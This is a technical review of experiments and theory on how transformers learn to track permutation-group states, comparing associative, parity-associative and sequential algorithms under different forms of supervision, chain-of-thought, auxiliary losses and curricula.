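To encourage the parity-associative algorithm, Li and colleagues first trained the whole model to predict only the parity of the state, then trained it to predict the full S3 state. GPT-2 and Pythia models trained this way from random weights learned the parity-associative algorithm. Pythia models pretrained on the Pile did too, although they would otherwise mostly have learned the associative algorithm.

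This effect is easier to understand than that of the topic documents. Parity-associative models master parity first even without parity pretraining, and the pretraining completes that phase in advance. The model then starts the state task already able to rule out three of the six answers, and building on this may be easier than learning a different procedure. Li similarly says in MIT's article that models that rely on a heuristic early in training start to build it into their mechanisms.

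The three results are not equally strong evidence. Pythia models with random weights tend to learn the parity-associative algorithm anyway, so their result adds little. The change in pretrained Pythia is more striking, but training the whole model on parity may have erased what it learned from the Pile, leaving it to behave like a Pythia model trained from scratch. The control with random documents doesn't rule this out, because a task with almost nothing to learn may leave the pretrained weights largely intact. A better control would be a learnable task unrelated to parity, such as predicting whether 123 or 213 has appeared more often so far. The GPT-2 result doesn't have this problem, because those models started from random weights and had no strong tendency toward one algorithm that they could return to.

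The early classification relies on a gap between parity accuracy and state accuracy. A model that can already compute parity when the state task begins will probably show this gap after 10,000 steps, whichever algorithm it later learns. The label could therefore reflect the earlier training more than the final algorithm.

Patching the fully trained models separately on same-parity and opposite-parity pairs would settle the question. Topic documents do not create this problem because they don't train a model on parity.

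### Adding parity to the loss

Training can also push a model to compute parity without a separate parity task. Li and colleagues attached a linear classifier to the hidden representations at an early layer, such as layer 3, where their probes had typically found parity. They added the classifier's error to the training loss, so training changed the model itself to make parity linearly readable at that layer.

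They tried two versions:

- The classifier predicts only the parity of the state.
- The classifier predicts the parity of the state together with the current update.

Both consistently led to the parity-associative algorithm on S3. Models trained with the combined target typically generalized better.

Li and colleagues included the update to keep it in the representation. Later layers need it to compute the parity complement, and a loss based only on parity does not train a model to preserve it. They do not show that losing the update caused the parity-only version to generalize less well. They could check by training a probe to read the update just after the chosen layer in both kinds of model.

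This loss makes parity readable at an early layer, so a parity probe at that layer can no longer help identify the algorithm, because later layers might not use parity. Intervening on the parity direction in the representation would show whether they do. If they do, changing "odd" to "even" while leaving the rest of the representation unchanged should change the final answer to a state of the other parity.

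The combined target, the update and the parity of the state, is exactly what each position holds after the first layer of the constant-depth algorithm for S3. The classifier therefore supplies the starting point of a complete algorithm that doesn't need to merge blocks, but the models still learned the parity-associative algorithm.

### Why topic documents might favour the associative algorithm

One possible explanation is the parity of the tokens. For example, a document made up mostly of odd permutations might give a model little practice at telling odd from even. The published probabilities can be used to check this. The table lists the two most common tokens in each topic and the share of odd tokens, which was calculated for this report by adding the paper's probabilities for 132, 213 and 321.

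| Topic | First set: commonest tokens | Odd share | Second set: commonest tokens | Odd share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 (85%), 132 (11%) | 96% | 123 (93%), 321 (7%) | 7% |
| 2 | 213 (66%), 123 (34%) | 66% | 321 (75%), 312 (25%) | 75% |
| 3 | 213 (94%), 312 (4%) | 96% | 123 (50%), 213 (46%) | 48% |
| 4 | 213 (71%), 321 (29%) | 99% | 123 (66%), 213 (34%) | 34% |

All four topics appear equally often on average, so about 89% of tokens are odd in the first set and 41% in the second. Both sets lead to the associative algorithm, even though the first has far more odd tokens than a random document and the second has somewhat fewer, so an excess of odd tokens does not explain the effect. This is perhaps to be expected, since a model with random weights cannot distinguish odd permutations from even ones.

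The tokens 123, 213 and 321 make up about 95% of the first set and 93% of the second, while 231 and 132 are rare in both. This similarity is probably an accident of the random draws, but it makes the second set a less different test than it might seem. The uneven token frequencies also allow a model to lower its loss without identifying any topics. Always predicting the overall frequencies reduces the average loss from 1.79, the value for six equally likely tokens, to about 1.07 in the first set and 1.20 in the second.

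Ordinary text also has uneven word frequencies. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews findings that, especially early in training, the predictions of recurrent networks and transformers closely follow n-gram probabilities, which reflect how often short sequences of words occur. Topic documents are the simplest case of this pattern, since only the frequencies of single tokens matter. Frequency learning may not explain both the topic results and the effect of the Pile on Pythia, because GPT-2 presumably learns word frequencies from text too, and text pretraining leaves it evenly split.

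Another possibility is that topic documents teach a model to respond smoothly to counts, which would make parity harder to learn. Both tasks require the model to gather information from the whole sequence, but one extra 321 among 60 tokens hardly changes the probable topics, while one extra odd update always reverses the parity.

Alternatively, the content of the documents may not matter much. Training on any structured sequence could produce useful attention patterns and more suitable weights, and this might help the associative algorithm simply because the model can then learn short products sooner.

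None of these explanations has direct support yet. The experiments below would help to separate them, starting from random weights each time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven token frequencies | Use a single topic with the average frequencies of the first set | Models still learn the associative algorithm |
| The particular tokens that are common | Exchange labels so that 132, 231 and 312 are common instead | The effect weakens |
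| Working out a document's topics | Use six distinct topics that together make all tokens equally common | Models still learn the associative algorithm |
| Smooth responses to counts | Train on whether the number of 123s so far is odd or even | The associative algorithm loses its advantage |
| Any learnable structure | Use documents in which each token depends only on the previous one | Models still learn the associative algorithm |

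Counting 123s is a useful task because 123 leaves every object in place and never affects the parity of the state, so a model could learn to alternate between odd and even without learning anything about the parity of permutations. Several causes could operate together, and then more than one of these experiments would give a positive result.

More basically, it is unclear whether topic documents hinder models from learning parity or help them learn to merge blocks. Li and colleagues write of tasks that "encourage or suppress the heuristics", which implies that the documents hinder learning parity. The proportions of models that learn each algorithm can't distinguish between these explanations, because either effect would produce more associative models.

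Training topic-pretrained models on parity alone would be more informative. If they learn it more slowly than models with random weights, the documents suppress parity. If they learn parity at the usual speed but learn short products faster, the documents help the associative algorithm. Varying the length of the topic stage would also help, since a real effect should grow as that stage gets longer, at least at first.

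### From three objects to five

Li and colleagues ran all these intermediate tasks on S3. Both algorithms also appear in models trained on S5, so the same tasks could influence which one a model learns there, but they might work less well. Parity makes up a much smaller part of the state in S5 than in S3, so a model pretrained on parity would still have to learn most of how to compose permutations. It might therefore be less likely to organise the rest of its computation around parity.

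Topic documents for S5 would need 120 distinct tokens instead of six. With the same β, each topic would spread its probability over more tokens, though some tokens would still be more likely than others within each topic, and a 100-token document would omit many permutations. The number of topics and β might then have effects that the S3 experiments couldn't show.

Even for S3, the last stage of training differs from the way language models normally learn. Permutation experiments usually train a model to map a sequence of updates to a sequence of states, and *Learning State-Tracking from Code* argues that this setup does not carry over to next-token prediction. The topic experiment trains the model on next-token prediction first and on this mapping second. It shows that a next-token objective can influence which algorithm a model learns later, when it has the correct state as a target at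 every position, but not which algorithm, if either, next-token prediction would produce without those targets.

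## How labels, written-out steps and auxiliary losses change what is tracked

Li and colleagues required their models to output the state after every update in a single forward pass. Other researchers have removed most of the targets, let the model write down each state before computing the next, or added losses that act on hidden representations. These changes strongly affect how many updates a model can follow. How they affect whether it learns the associative or the parity-associative algorithm is unknown, because the studies did not use the patching tests that distinguish the two.

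### How often the state is a target

In 2022, Liu and colleagues hid states at random during training on S5 and found that transformers failed, while an LSTM still learned the task. They measured only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the failed transformers learned part of the state or nothing.

The experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* can distinguish these outcomes. They use small transformers trained from scratch on parity and on four groups: S5, A5, Z60 (the numbers 0 to 59 under addition modulo 60) and A4 × Z5 (which pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5). Each group except S5 has 60 elements, so a random guess is right one time in 60. The table shows how often four-layer models give the correct final state after 128 updates, except that the middle entry for parity covers lengths from 8 to 256.

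| Training | Parity | Z60 | A4 × Z5 | S5 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, with or without filler tokens | 50% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Correct state as a target at every position | At least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs | 100% | 25% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| States written out as text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the models were trained only on the final answer, their average accuracy on the four groups stayed within 0.12 percentage points of guessing at every length, even for sums of eight numbers modulo 60. Filler tokens, which add positions for computation but no information, did not help. On parity, these models reached 66% accuracy with eight bits and 50% with more.

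Longer training did not change this for the parity of an S5 product. After 120,000 steps, parity accuracy was still between 46% and 51%. Training on parity before the product did not help either. This differs from the parity pretraining result of Li and colleagues, probably because their models had a parity target at every position, while these had one per sequence.

Training with targets at every position let most runs learn parity, but it led to only a partial solution on A4 × Z5. This group has 15 quotient classes of four elements each, and the classes combine commutatively. The models predicted the class with at least 99.9% accuracy and the exact element with 25% accuracy, so they tracked the class but did no better than chance at picking the element within it. These accuracies don't show what steps the models use to track the class.

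The differences among the S5 runs resemble the difference between the two algorithms. Six of eight runs learned the parity of the final state after 32 updates, five of eight after 64, and all eight after 128. The runs that learned parity identified the exact state roughly one time in 60, as expected from guessing among states of the correct parity. Nearly all the others identified it about one time in 120, as expected from guessing among all 120 states.

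The runs that learned parity resemble the parity-associative model of Li and colleagues partway through training, when it could predict the parity of long products but not yet the state. The other runs could be associative models whose four layers are too few to cover the whole sequence, or they could have learned little. Plotting parity and state accuracy at every position would help to distinguish these explanations. If the runs without parity still track the state exactly over the first 20 or 30 updates, they have learned some way of composing permutations that fails only on longer sequences.

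Depth limits how far into a sequence the model can track state, even when it has a target at every position. *Ceiling of a Task* measures this distance as the tracked prefix, the last position before accuracy first falls below 90%. On A5, the tracked prefix was about 8 updates with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

Each doubling of the depth multiplied the tracked prefix by almost four, so the prefix grew roughly with the square of the number of layers. In the simplest version of the associative algorithm, where each layer merges two blocks, models with two, four and eight layers would track 4, 16 and 256 updates. The two-layer models tracked more updates than that, and the eight-layer models tracked fewer. But three depths are too few to establish a curve, and the eight-layer models may just have needed more training.

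The numbers also depend heavily on the setup. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, an eight-layer transformer should track only about 31 updates of A5. Their stricter accuracy threshold and longer training sequences may explain some of the gap with the newer paper. Results also vary within the newer paper. Its eight-layer models trained on sequences of 64 updates were right 88.6% of the time at the last position, although models of the same depth tracked about 110 updates in longer sequences.

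For the code version of their task, Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained language model, on records of Python sessions in which 64 commands rearrange the values of five variables. They made the labels sparser by spacing out the print statements, from one after every command to one after every fourth command. Accuracy fell quickly as the labels became sparser, even when each command only swapped two variables. When commands could apply any permutation, the model did not learn the task.

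The model is trained to predict each printed value and can also read that value later in the text. If a print statement shows that variable b holds 3, the model can track the 3 from there and ignore how b came to hold it. Spacing print statements further apart therefore removes both training targets and values the model could read, and the experiment does not show which change matters more. Leaving every print statement in the text but excluding some from the training loss could separate the two effects.

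Siems and colleagues also trained models with 280 million parameters from scratch, with print statements up to eight commands apart. The linear recurrent network that succeeded where the transformer failed, a version of DeltaNet, did so in all five runs, and they identified part of its mechanism. Each update multiplies the network's memory by the matrix

I − βkkᵀ,

where k is a vector of length 1. With β = 2 this matrix is a reflection, and if k points from the direction of one variable to that of another, the reflection swaps them. One head in layer 12 regularly set β close to 2. Restricting β in that head badly damaged accuracy, while restricting it in any other head of the layer had no effect. They did no such analysis of the transformer.

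### Writing the states down

A model that writes out every state as text, one form of chain of thought, can use the sequential algorithm without a layer for each update. To produce sₜ, it needs only the update aₜ and the state sₜ₋₁, which it has just written. Every token it writes starts another pass through all the layers, so 100 updates take 100 passes, each with one multiplication.

Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can lead a transformer to compute each state from the previous one. They had the model write its states on a scratchpad and gave its attention a recency bias, which favours nearby tokens. This bias makes the latest state easy to find and makes it harder to collect information from the whole sequence.

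A model that has learned to write out its states may depend on writing them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, replacing the written states with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy on A5 from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%. This drop is unsurprising because four layers cannot track long A5 sequences in one pass. But accuracy on parity also fell to chance, although models with the same architecture can learn to compute parity without writing anything. Learning the written procedure evidently did not teach these models a parallel algorithm that they could use without the written states.

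Reinforcement learning did not remove the need for written-out states. Starting from partly trained models, 1,500 steps of training with a reward only for the correct final answer brought accuracy on 32 updates of A5 to between 71% and 80% with written states, but accuracy was still at chance without them.

These models also needed to write every state. When the training text contained only every second state, or fewer, four-layer models stayed at chance for all lengths from 16 to 128. They may have failed because no target showed the result of a single multiplication, so they had to learn a product of several elements at once. Too little depth is unlikely to be the reason, because four-layer models with a target at every position track about 30 updates in one pass.

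Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, obtained a different result when they left out states at random. Linear probes could read the next state and the two after it from the hidden representation at the last position, so the model had apparently learned to process up to three updates in one pass. Random omission leaves many pairs of consecutive states in the training text, so a model can learn single steps before longer ones. This may explain the different result, but the setups also differ in other ways, so the explanation needs a direct test.

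Zhang and colleagues went further than most of this research in identifying an algorithm. They trained GPT-2 models to write out states for Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5. Single-layer models learned sequences of up to 100 updates in all three groups, while single-layer transformers that did not write out states failed on long sequences.

One experiment tested whether the model used the states it had written out. The group elements were divided into subsets, and each training sequence drew its updates from only one subset, while the test sequences mixed updates from different subsets. A model that relied only on the updates would face unfamiliar combinations, but one that multiplied the last state by the next update would already have seen each step in training. The transformer's accuracy remained perfect on the test sequences, but an LSTM's did not.

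Activation patching on twelve-layer models then showed that the step depended mainly on the first MLP at the position of the next update and the last few MLPs at the position where the model writes its answer. Attention heads mattered much less. A5 has 3,600 pairs of a previous state and an update, and exactly 60 of them lead to each possible next state. Neurons in the last MLP tended to be active for the pairs that lead to one particular state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of these neurons to a state, and 15.5% matched the correct 60 pairs perfectly.

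Another test compared the sets of active neurons for different prompts. It measured the overlap between two sets A and B as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which should be 1 when the prompts lead to the same state and 0 when they lead to different states. A score that combines both requirements averaged 0.991.

The clearest evidence for the sequential algorithm comes from introducing errors into the written states. Changing earlier states made almost no difference, but changing the most recent one reduced accuracy to 1.7%. A model using the sequential algorithm would fail in this way because it multiplies the most recent state by the next update, so a wrong state gives a wrong answer. A model that recomputed the state from all the updates would still have answered correctly. After Zhang and colleagues included such errors in training, accuracy recovered to 89.6%. They suspect that the model learned to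 retrieve the correct state from the hidden representation at the preceding position, where it had computed that state to predict it.

The evidence does not show how the MLPs multiply. They have only 3,600 pairs to learn, and a memorised multiplication table could produce the same groups of neurons as a rule based on the structure of A5.

A model that learns the sequential algorithm may still fail on longer sequences. Zhang and colleagues trained models without position encodings on sequences of up to 20 updates. Accuracy fell from 99% at length 20 to 87% at length 22, then to 24% at length 24 and zero at length 30, while an LSTM stayed at 100%. The multiplication is the same at every length, but the model also has to find the right update in a longer list.

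*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* studies this search mathematically. Each problem is a list of clauses such as b = g(a), which means that applying g to the value of a gives the value of b. The model is a one-layer transformer without position encodings. After it writes the value of a, it must attend to that value and to the clause that defines b, then apply g. The paper proves that gradient descent learns this sequential algorithm. Attention maps from trained models show attention to both the value and the clause.

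How sharply attention concentrates on those targets depends on the group action. In a cyclic group, exactly one element takes a given state to another. But when S5 acts on the position of one object, several permutations can make the same move. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations move the object from place 2 to place 5. According to the paper, this ambiguity introduces distractors that make attention less focused. A model trained on short cyclic problems can solve much longer ones, but a model trained on permutations can solve problems only up to a constant multiple of the training length.

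Each round of further training on the model's own solutions doubles the length it can solve, so going from 8 updates to 128 would take four rounds. The result is for tracking the location of a single object, which has only five possible values, whereas the S5 word problem has 120 states.

### Losses on hidden representations

A model can also learn to carry its state forward without writing it as text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a small network that receives the final-layer vector hₜ and the next token and predicts the following vector, hₜ₊₁. Writing the prediction as ĥₜ₊₁, the loss is

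next-token loss + λ₁ × distance(ĥₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ × KL divergence between the token predictions from hₜ₊₁ and ĥₜ₊₁.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the added terms. Both terms treat hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target, so training cannot reduce the loss by making all the targets alike. The small network can also predict several steps ahead by taking its own output as input.

The paper proves that if the next-token predictions and the vector predictions are both exact, hₜ must be a belief state, meaning that it contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. This is because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token, and hₜ and that token together give hₜ₊₁. Repeating these two steps generates the rest of the sequence without using earlier tokens. Next-token training alone does not guarantee a belief state, because attention can look up earlier tokens at any step.

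One of the main experiments uses taxi routes through Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection. The table compares three training objectives. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens instead of a future vector.

| Measure | Next token | Multi-token | Next latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same continuation after different routes to one place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
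| Effective rank of the hidden vectors | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden vectors vary in. It would be 50 if they varied equally in 50 directions and in no others. Next-latent prediction reduced it to a third of its usual value, but multi-token prediction reduced it almost as much, so most of the reduction does not require a loss on hidden vectors. A benefit more specific to next-latent prediction is that the model more often treats different routes to the same place alike. These results describe the representation and the model's performance but do not identify an algorithm.

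For permutations, the theorem would require the last layer to represent the current state, which both the associative and the parity-associative algorithm already do. The loss therefore doesn't obviously favour either, though it might do so indirectly, for example by making the model less likely to keep unfinished block products in its final vectors. The small network is not needed at test time, so the transformer still has to compute the state in one pass, with the same limits on depth.

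Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, remove that limit by feeding the model's output back into its input. Each position receives the next token and the probability distribution the model predicted at the previous position. In the S5 task, this distribution covers the 120 possible states, so the model receives an estimate of the current state along with the next update, much as if it had written the state down.

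Training such a model normally means processing the positions one after another. Tirosh and colleagues avoid this by taking the distributions from a separate teacher model, which has already processed the sequence. The student learns from the correct answers as well as from the teacher's distributions, and towards the end of training it switches to its own. They tested this on S5 with two-layer models trained on sequences of up to 16 updates:

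| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trained eight times as long | Solves up to 6 updates; at chance from 12 |
| Feedback model with this transformer as teacher | 100% at 12 updates; about half correct at 16; fails on longer sequences |
| Feedback model with a recurrent teacher | Solves up to 16 updates; 96% at 32; 65% at 64 |

The second row is surprising because the teacher gets only 3% of sequences right at 12 updates. A possible explanation is that the teacher is reliable for about the first six updates, which gives the student enough correct examples of how an update changes the state. If the student learns this single-step rule, it can keep applying it to its own correct states after the teacher starts making errors.

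A rule that used only the fed-back state and the next update would work at any length, but this student fails beyond 16 updates. It may combine the fed-back state with other information from earlier positions. Tirosh and colleagues report only accuracy for this task. To test for the sequential algorithm, they could replace the fed-back distribution with one for a different permutation. If the student uses that algorithm, its final answer should be the new permutation multiplied by the remaining updates.

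Looped transformers can also carry a state forward, because they apply the same layers repeatedly. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied how labels for the intermediate steps affect what each loop does. Their models run a block of two layers eight times. They receive a permutation of ten nodes and a starting node, and have to find the node reached after eight steps. This amounts to multiplying eight copies of the permutation and following a single object.

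They trained five pairs of models with the same starting weights and inputs. One model in each pair had a target only after the last loop. The other also had the correct node as a target after each of the first seven loops, with the loss

ℓ₈ + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₇)/7,

where ℓₜ is the prediction error after loop t.

To find out which steps a model could perform, Wu and colleagues froze its weights and trained a linear map to adjust the hidden representation before one more loop. The map works on each token separately, so it can't follow the graph by itself.

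| Targets during training | One step further | Two steps further |
|---|---|---|
| After the last loop only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| After every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

Models trained with targets after every loop reliably moved one step at a time, while models trained with only the final target could more often be made to move two. The two-step difference appeared in all five pairs. These results are stronger evidence than accuracy on the original task because they show that the supervision changed which operations the frozen layers could perform, but they do not establish a full algorithm.

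In other models with only a final target, the prediction sometimes advanced one node per loop and sometimes two. Wu and colleagues found part of the mechanism in another set of such models, which had six loops. When they copied attention patterns from a run that moved two steps into a run that moved one, the share of two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, so attention largely determines how far a loop moves.

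The associative algorithm would double the distance with each loop, so it could cover eight steps in three loops. The published trajectories show no such doubling, but they show only which node the output layer would predict. A model could square the whole permutation internally without the doubling appearing in these trajectories.

These models learned from final answers alone, which the small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* could not do. The task may be part of the reason. If the permutation is random, the cycle containing the starting node is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 10. Eight steps lead back to the start when the cycle length is 1, 2, 4 or 8, so repeating the starting node is right 40% of the time. For lengths 3, 6 and 7, the answer is one or two steps ahead. A model can therefore make progress by learning short walks first, whereas a product of many independent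 permutations has no such easy cases.

Targets after every step can also limit how many steps a model completes. Wu and colleagues trained Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, to remove adjacent pairs of antonyms from a list one pair at a time. All models ran four loops. Those with a target after every loop removed one pair per loop, while those with only a final target usually had the answer for up to four removals by the third loop. With a trained linear map, the final-target model reached 98.0% accuracy on five to eight removals, compared with 7.8% for the model with a target after every loop. This comparison is less controlled than the one with graphs, because the final-target model was trained on requests for different numbers of removals and the other only on requests for four.

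## Why training misses algorithms that a transformer could run

A construction proves that some setting of a transformer's weights runs an algorithm, but gradient descent may never reach that setting. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. If an algorithm lowers the loss only once all its parts are in place, the gradient does not point toward it early in training.

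Two of the four algorithms that Li and colleagues considered never appeared in their models. The models cannot run the sequential algorithm. They could easily run the constant-depth algorithm for S3, but did not learn it in training.

### The sequential algorithm runs out of layers

A twelve-layer model is far too shallow to run the sequential algorithm on 100 updates, so the algorithm's absence is weak evidence about training. Shorter sequences would be a fairer test. The algorithm needs nine layers to process ten updates, so a twelve-layer model could have run it in the first stage of the length curriculum, which used the first ten updates. Li and colleagues report accuracy for that stage but no patching, so it is unclear which algorithm those models used.

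Training on targets at every position probably discourages the sequential algorithm even there. A third working layer raises the number of finished positions from three to four in the sequential algorithm, but from four to eight in the associative one. Training should favour the algorithm that gains more per layer, though this is inferred from the counts and not measured.

### A signed count that no model learned

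S3 models that learn the parity-associative algorithm come close to the constant-depth one. After computing parity, they would only need to add the signed rotations modulo 3, but they instead combine the parity complements block by block.

The reason for this is a matter of conjecture. Li and colleagues offer no explanation. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how neural networks learn to multiply group elements, leaves open when training leads transformers to algebraic shortcuts of this kind.

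Missing inputs are an unlikely cause. When Li and colleagues added a loss that made both the parity and the current update readable at an early layer, the models still learned the parity-associative algorithm. The size of the lookup table doesn't explain much either. If each rotation counts as −1, 0 or 1, the signed total over 100 updates has 201 possible values, from −100 to 100, while the number of odd updates has 101. On random sequences, the standard deviation is about 8 for the signed total and 5 for the number of odd updates. The table for signed totals is larger, but not too large for a model that has learned the table for odd updates.

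A more plausible obstacle is that the signed count works only if parity is right almost everywhere. One wrong sign changes the total by two, which always changes the remainder. Suppose a model's early layers get parity right 99% of the time at each position, with independent errors. Only updates that contain a rotation need a sign, and these make up two thirds of random updates, so only about half of all sequences of 100 updates would have no wrong sign. At 95% accuracy, only about 3% would. Merging can start from single updates, whose parity depends only on the update itself, so it can be useful while the parity of long sequences is still unreliable.

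However, the order in which the model learned counts against this explanation. The parity-associative model that Li and colleagues followed had learned parity over all 100 positions before it learned the state, so by then its parity might have been accurate enough for a signed count.

Four-layer models are a useful test because they have enough layers for the constant-depth S3 algorithm but not for the tree over 100 updates. *Ceiling of a Task* provides a similar test with four-layer models on A4 × Z5, which is also solvable in two commutative steps. These models tracked the commutative quotient class and guessed the rest, so having too few layers for the tree evidently did not lead them to learn a second round of counting.

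For S5 there is less to explain, because a comparable shortcut probably does not exist.

### A composition task that final answers do not teach

The gap between representing and learning is easier to study in a task with known bounds on both. Wang and colleagues prove such bounds for k-fold composition. An object starts at place x among N places and moves according to a hidden permutation π₁, an input permutation σ₁, a second hidden permutation π₂, and so on up to σₖ. Each example supplies a starting place and new input permutations, while the hidden permutations stay the same. The learner has to predict where the object ends up.

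With three places and k = 2, take π₁ = 231, σ₁ = 213, π₂ = 132 and σ₂ = 312. An object that starts at place 1 moves to 2, returns to 1, stays there and then moves to 3. The learner sees σ₁, σ₂, the starting place 1 and the answer 3, but not the hidden permutations π₁ and π₂.

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute this function once its weights contain the hidden permutations. Wang and colleagues show that finding them from full-length examples is hard for any learner that works through statistical queries. Such a learner chooses a function g of an input and its answer, and receives the average of g over all possible examples, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. For instance, it might query how often the answer is 3 when σ₂ sends 1 to 3.

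Gradient descent resembles this process because a gradient is the average of a quantity computed from each example. An average over n examples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples.

Their theorem states that a statistical-query learner with a small enough error rate must make at least N^Ω(k) queries or use a tolerance of at most N^−Ω(k), where the exponent Ω(k) grows at least in proportion to k. Either the computation or the number of examples therefore grows exponentially with the length of the composition. A learner with unlimited computation would need a number of examples only roughly proportional to kN, so the information in the examples is not the bottleneck.

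The reason is that a partly correct guess about the hidden permutations earns almost no credit. Suppose the guess for πᵢ agrees with the true permutation on mᵢ of the N places. A formula in the paper's proof then gives the probability that the guess predicts the right final place:

1/N + (N − 1)/N × the product of all (mᵢ − 1)/(N − 1), with i running from 1 to k.

The first term is chance accuracy, which is 20% with five places. If three of the five are right in every hidden permutation, each factor in the product is one half. Accuracy is then 60% with one permutation, 25% with four, and 20.001% with sixteen. A few hundred examples can be enough to detect the advantage over chance with four permutations, but detecting it with sixteen takes roughly a billion.

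If the guess for one hidden permutation matches it in exactly one place, that guess's factor is zero and accuracy is exactly at chance, even if the other fifteen guesses are perfect. Two random permutations agree in one place on average, so a learner that starts with no information about the hidden permutations gets hardly any signal about which guess to improve.

### Shorter compositions as stepping stones

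Shorter examples remove this obstacle. In the curriculum that Wang and colleagues analyse, a transformer trains on single pairs of hidden and input permutations, then on compositions of two pairs, four, eight and so on up to k. They prove that gradient descent learns the task this way, and that the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially in k and N.

In the first stage, the answer for place j in block i is σᵢ(πᵢ(j)). The token for place πᵢ(j) in that block always holds this answer, while tokens in other blocks hold it only by chance. The gradient therefore raises attention from place j to place πᵢ(j), which stores the hidden permutation in the attention weights. In the next stage, the first layer already supplies the single steps, so the second layer only has to learn which two to join. Each later layer also has one new connection to learn, so the model never has to find many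 permutations at once.

A second theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for training on all these lengths together, without separate stages. In the proof, the layers still learn in order. A layer whose attention weights are zero averages over all tokens and passes on no useful signal, so the layers above it receive essentially no gradient. The first layer learns from the shortest compositions, then the second can start learning, and so on.

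On the order of k⁴N⁶ examples are sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 16 and N = 5 that is about a billion, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of examples grows than for estimating it. In experiments with the architecture from the proofs, a five-layer model learned compositions of sixteen through the curriculum, and a four-layer model learned compositions of eight from the mixture.

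Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer, with MLPs and learned embeddings, on compositions of one, two and four pairs. It learned the four-pair task from a mixture of 100,000 examples, but a model trained only on four-pair compositions did not. This experiment is more persuasive for ordinary models, though a composition of four pairs is short.

### What carries over to the word problem

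The lower bound does not apply directly to S3 or S5, because it depends on the learner having to find the right hidden permutations among (N!)ᵏ possible choices. The word problem has a single fixed multiplication rule and nothing hidden between the updates, and a lower bound for a large class of possible targets does not imply one for a single target known in advance.

The positive results also have limits. The transformers in the proofs have attention but no MLPs, and Wang and colleagues fix the value matrices, which determine what attention copies, to suit the construction. They show that if these matrices also started at zero, their expected gradient would be zero, so training would need some other help to learn them. The link between statistical queries and gradient descent is heuristic, because the theorem allows the worst possible error within the tolerance, whereas gradient noise is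 random.

The lower bound also assumes that the learner sees only full-length examples with their final answers. Li and colleagues instead trained their models with a target at every position, so a sequence of 100 updates also includes the product of the first two updates, the first three, and so on. This suggests that dense supervision provides a mixture of problems from easy to hard without anyone designing a curriculum.

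Each of the 900,000 training sequences includes the easiest part of that mixture, a target for the product of its first two updates. Each of the 36 ordered pairs of updates in S3 appears about 25,000 times per epoch, and each of the 14,400 pairs in S5 appears about 62 times. A model can therefore train on the whole multiplication table many times before it has to compute long products.

The analogy is inexact because Wang and colleagues' shorter compositions can begin at any block, while the targets in the word problem always begin at the first update. No target covers updates 40 to 47 alone, for example, so the model has to reuse a multiplication it learned at the start of the sequence. This is possible because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, but its attention heads still have to fetch the right blocks in the middle of the sequence.

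This would help explain why dense targets let models learn long products at all. It does not explain why some models compute parity separately, since the short products train both algorithms.

### Why parity can be hard and still come first

Parity is considered difficult for transformers, partly because it is highly sensitive to changes in its input. Changing any single update from odd to even reverses the answer but moves an average over 100 updates by only 0.01.

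Parity is hard to learn compared with less sensitive functions, such as a majority vote, yet the parity-associative models learn it before anything else about long products. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the alternative to parity in the word problem is the full state, which includes parity. A model can therefore learn parity before the full state of long sequences, or learn both at the same time as the associative models do, but it can't learn the full state first.

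Dense targets are one of several features of the training setup that make parity easier to learn, because they let the model learn small totals before large ones. At the second position, the number of odd updates is only 0, 1 or 2. The two-update products already show which tokens have the same parity, since two odd updates always give 123, 231 or 312. *Ceiling of a Task* found a difference between training on dense targets and training on final answers alone, which is consistent with this explanation.

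Wang and colleagues compare their task with a harder version of parity, in which the answer depends on an unknown set of k bits in a longer string. There too, the complexity of learning from statistical queries grows exponentially with k, and intermediate targets can make it polynomial. But in the permutation task every position counts, and the model has to discover which tokens are odd, which doesn't depend on their position. Six tokens can be divided into two labelled groups in only 64 ways, but 120 tokens can be divided in about 10³⁶ ways.

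A fixed length also makes the task easier, because the model can give the right answer for totals that are common in training without learning a rule that works for every total. Heo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of length 128, again with a target at every position, and then tested it on parity at length 256. It got none of the test sequences completely right. This measure is strict, since a model with 98% accuracy at each of 256 positions and independent errors would get fewer than 1% of sequences completely right. Still, the result shows that dense targets alone do not teach parity in a form that works on longer sequences.

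The token format probably matters too. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, each token stands for a whole permutation, so its embedding can store whether the permutation is odd. If a permutation such as 42315 were split into five digit tokens, the model would have to work out the parity of each update before it could count the odd ones. It could do this by counting how many of the ten pairs of digits are out of order, and swapping any two digits would change the parity. Training otherwise identical models on both formats would show how much of the early success with parity comes from giving each permutation its own token.

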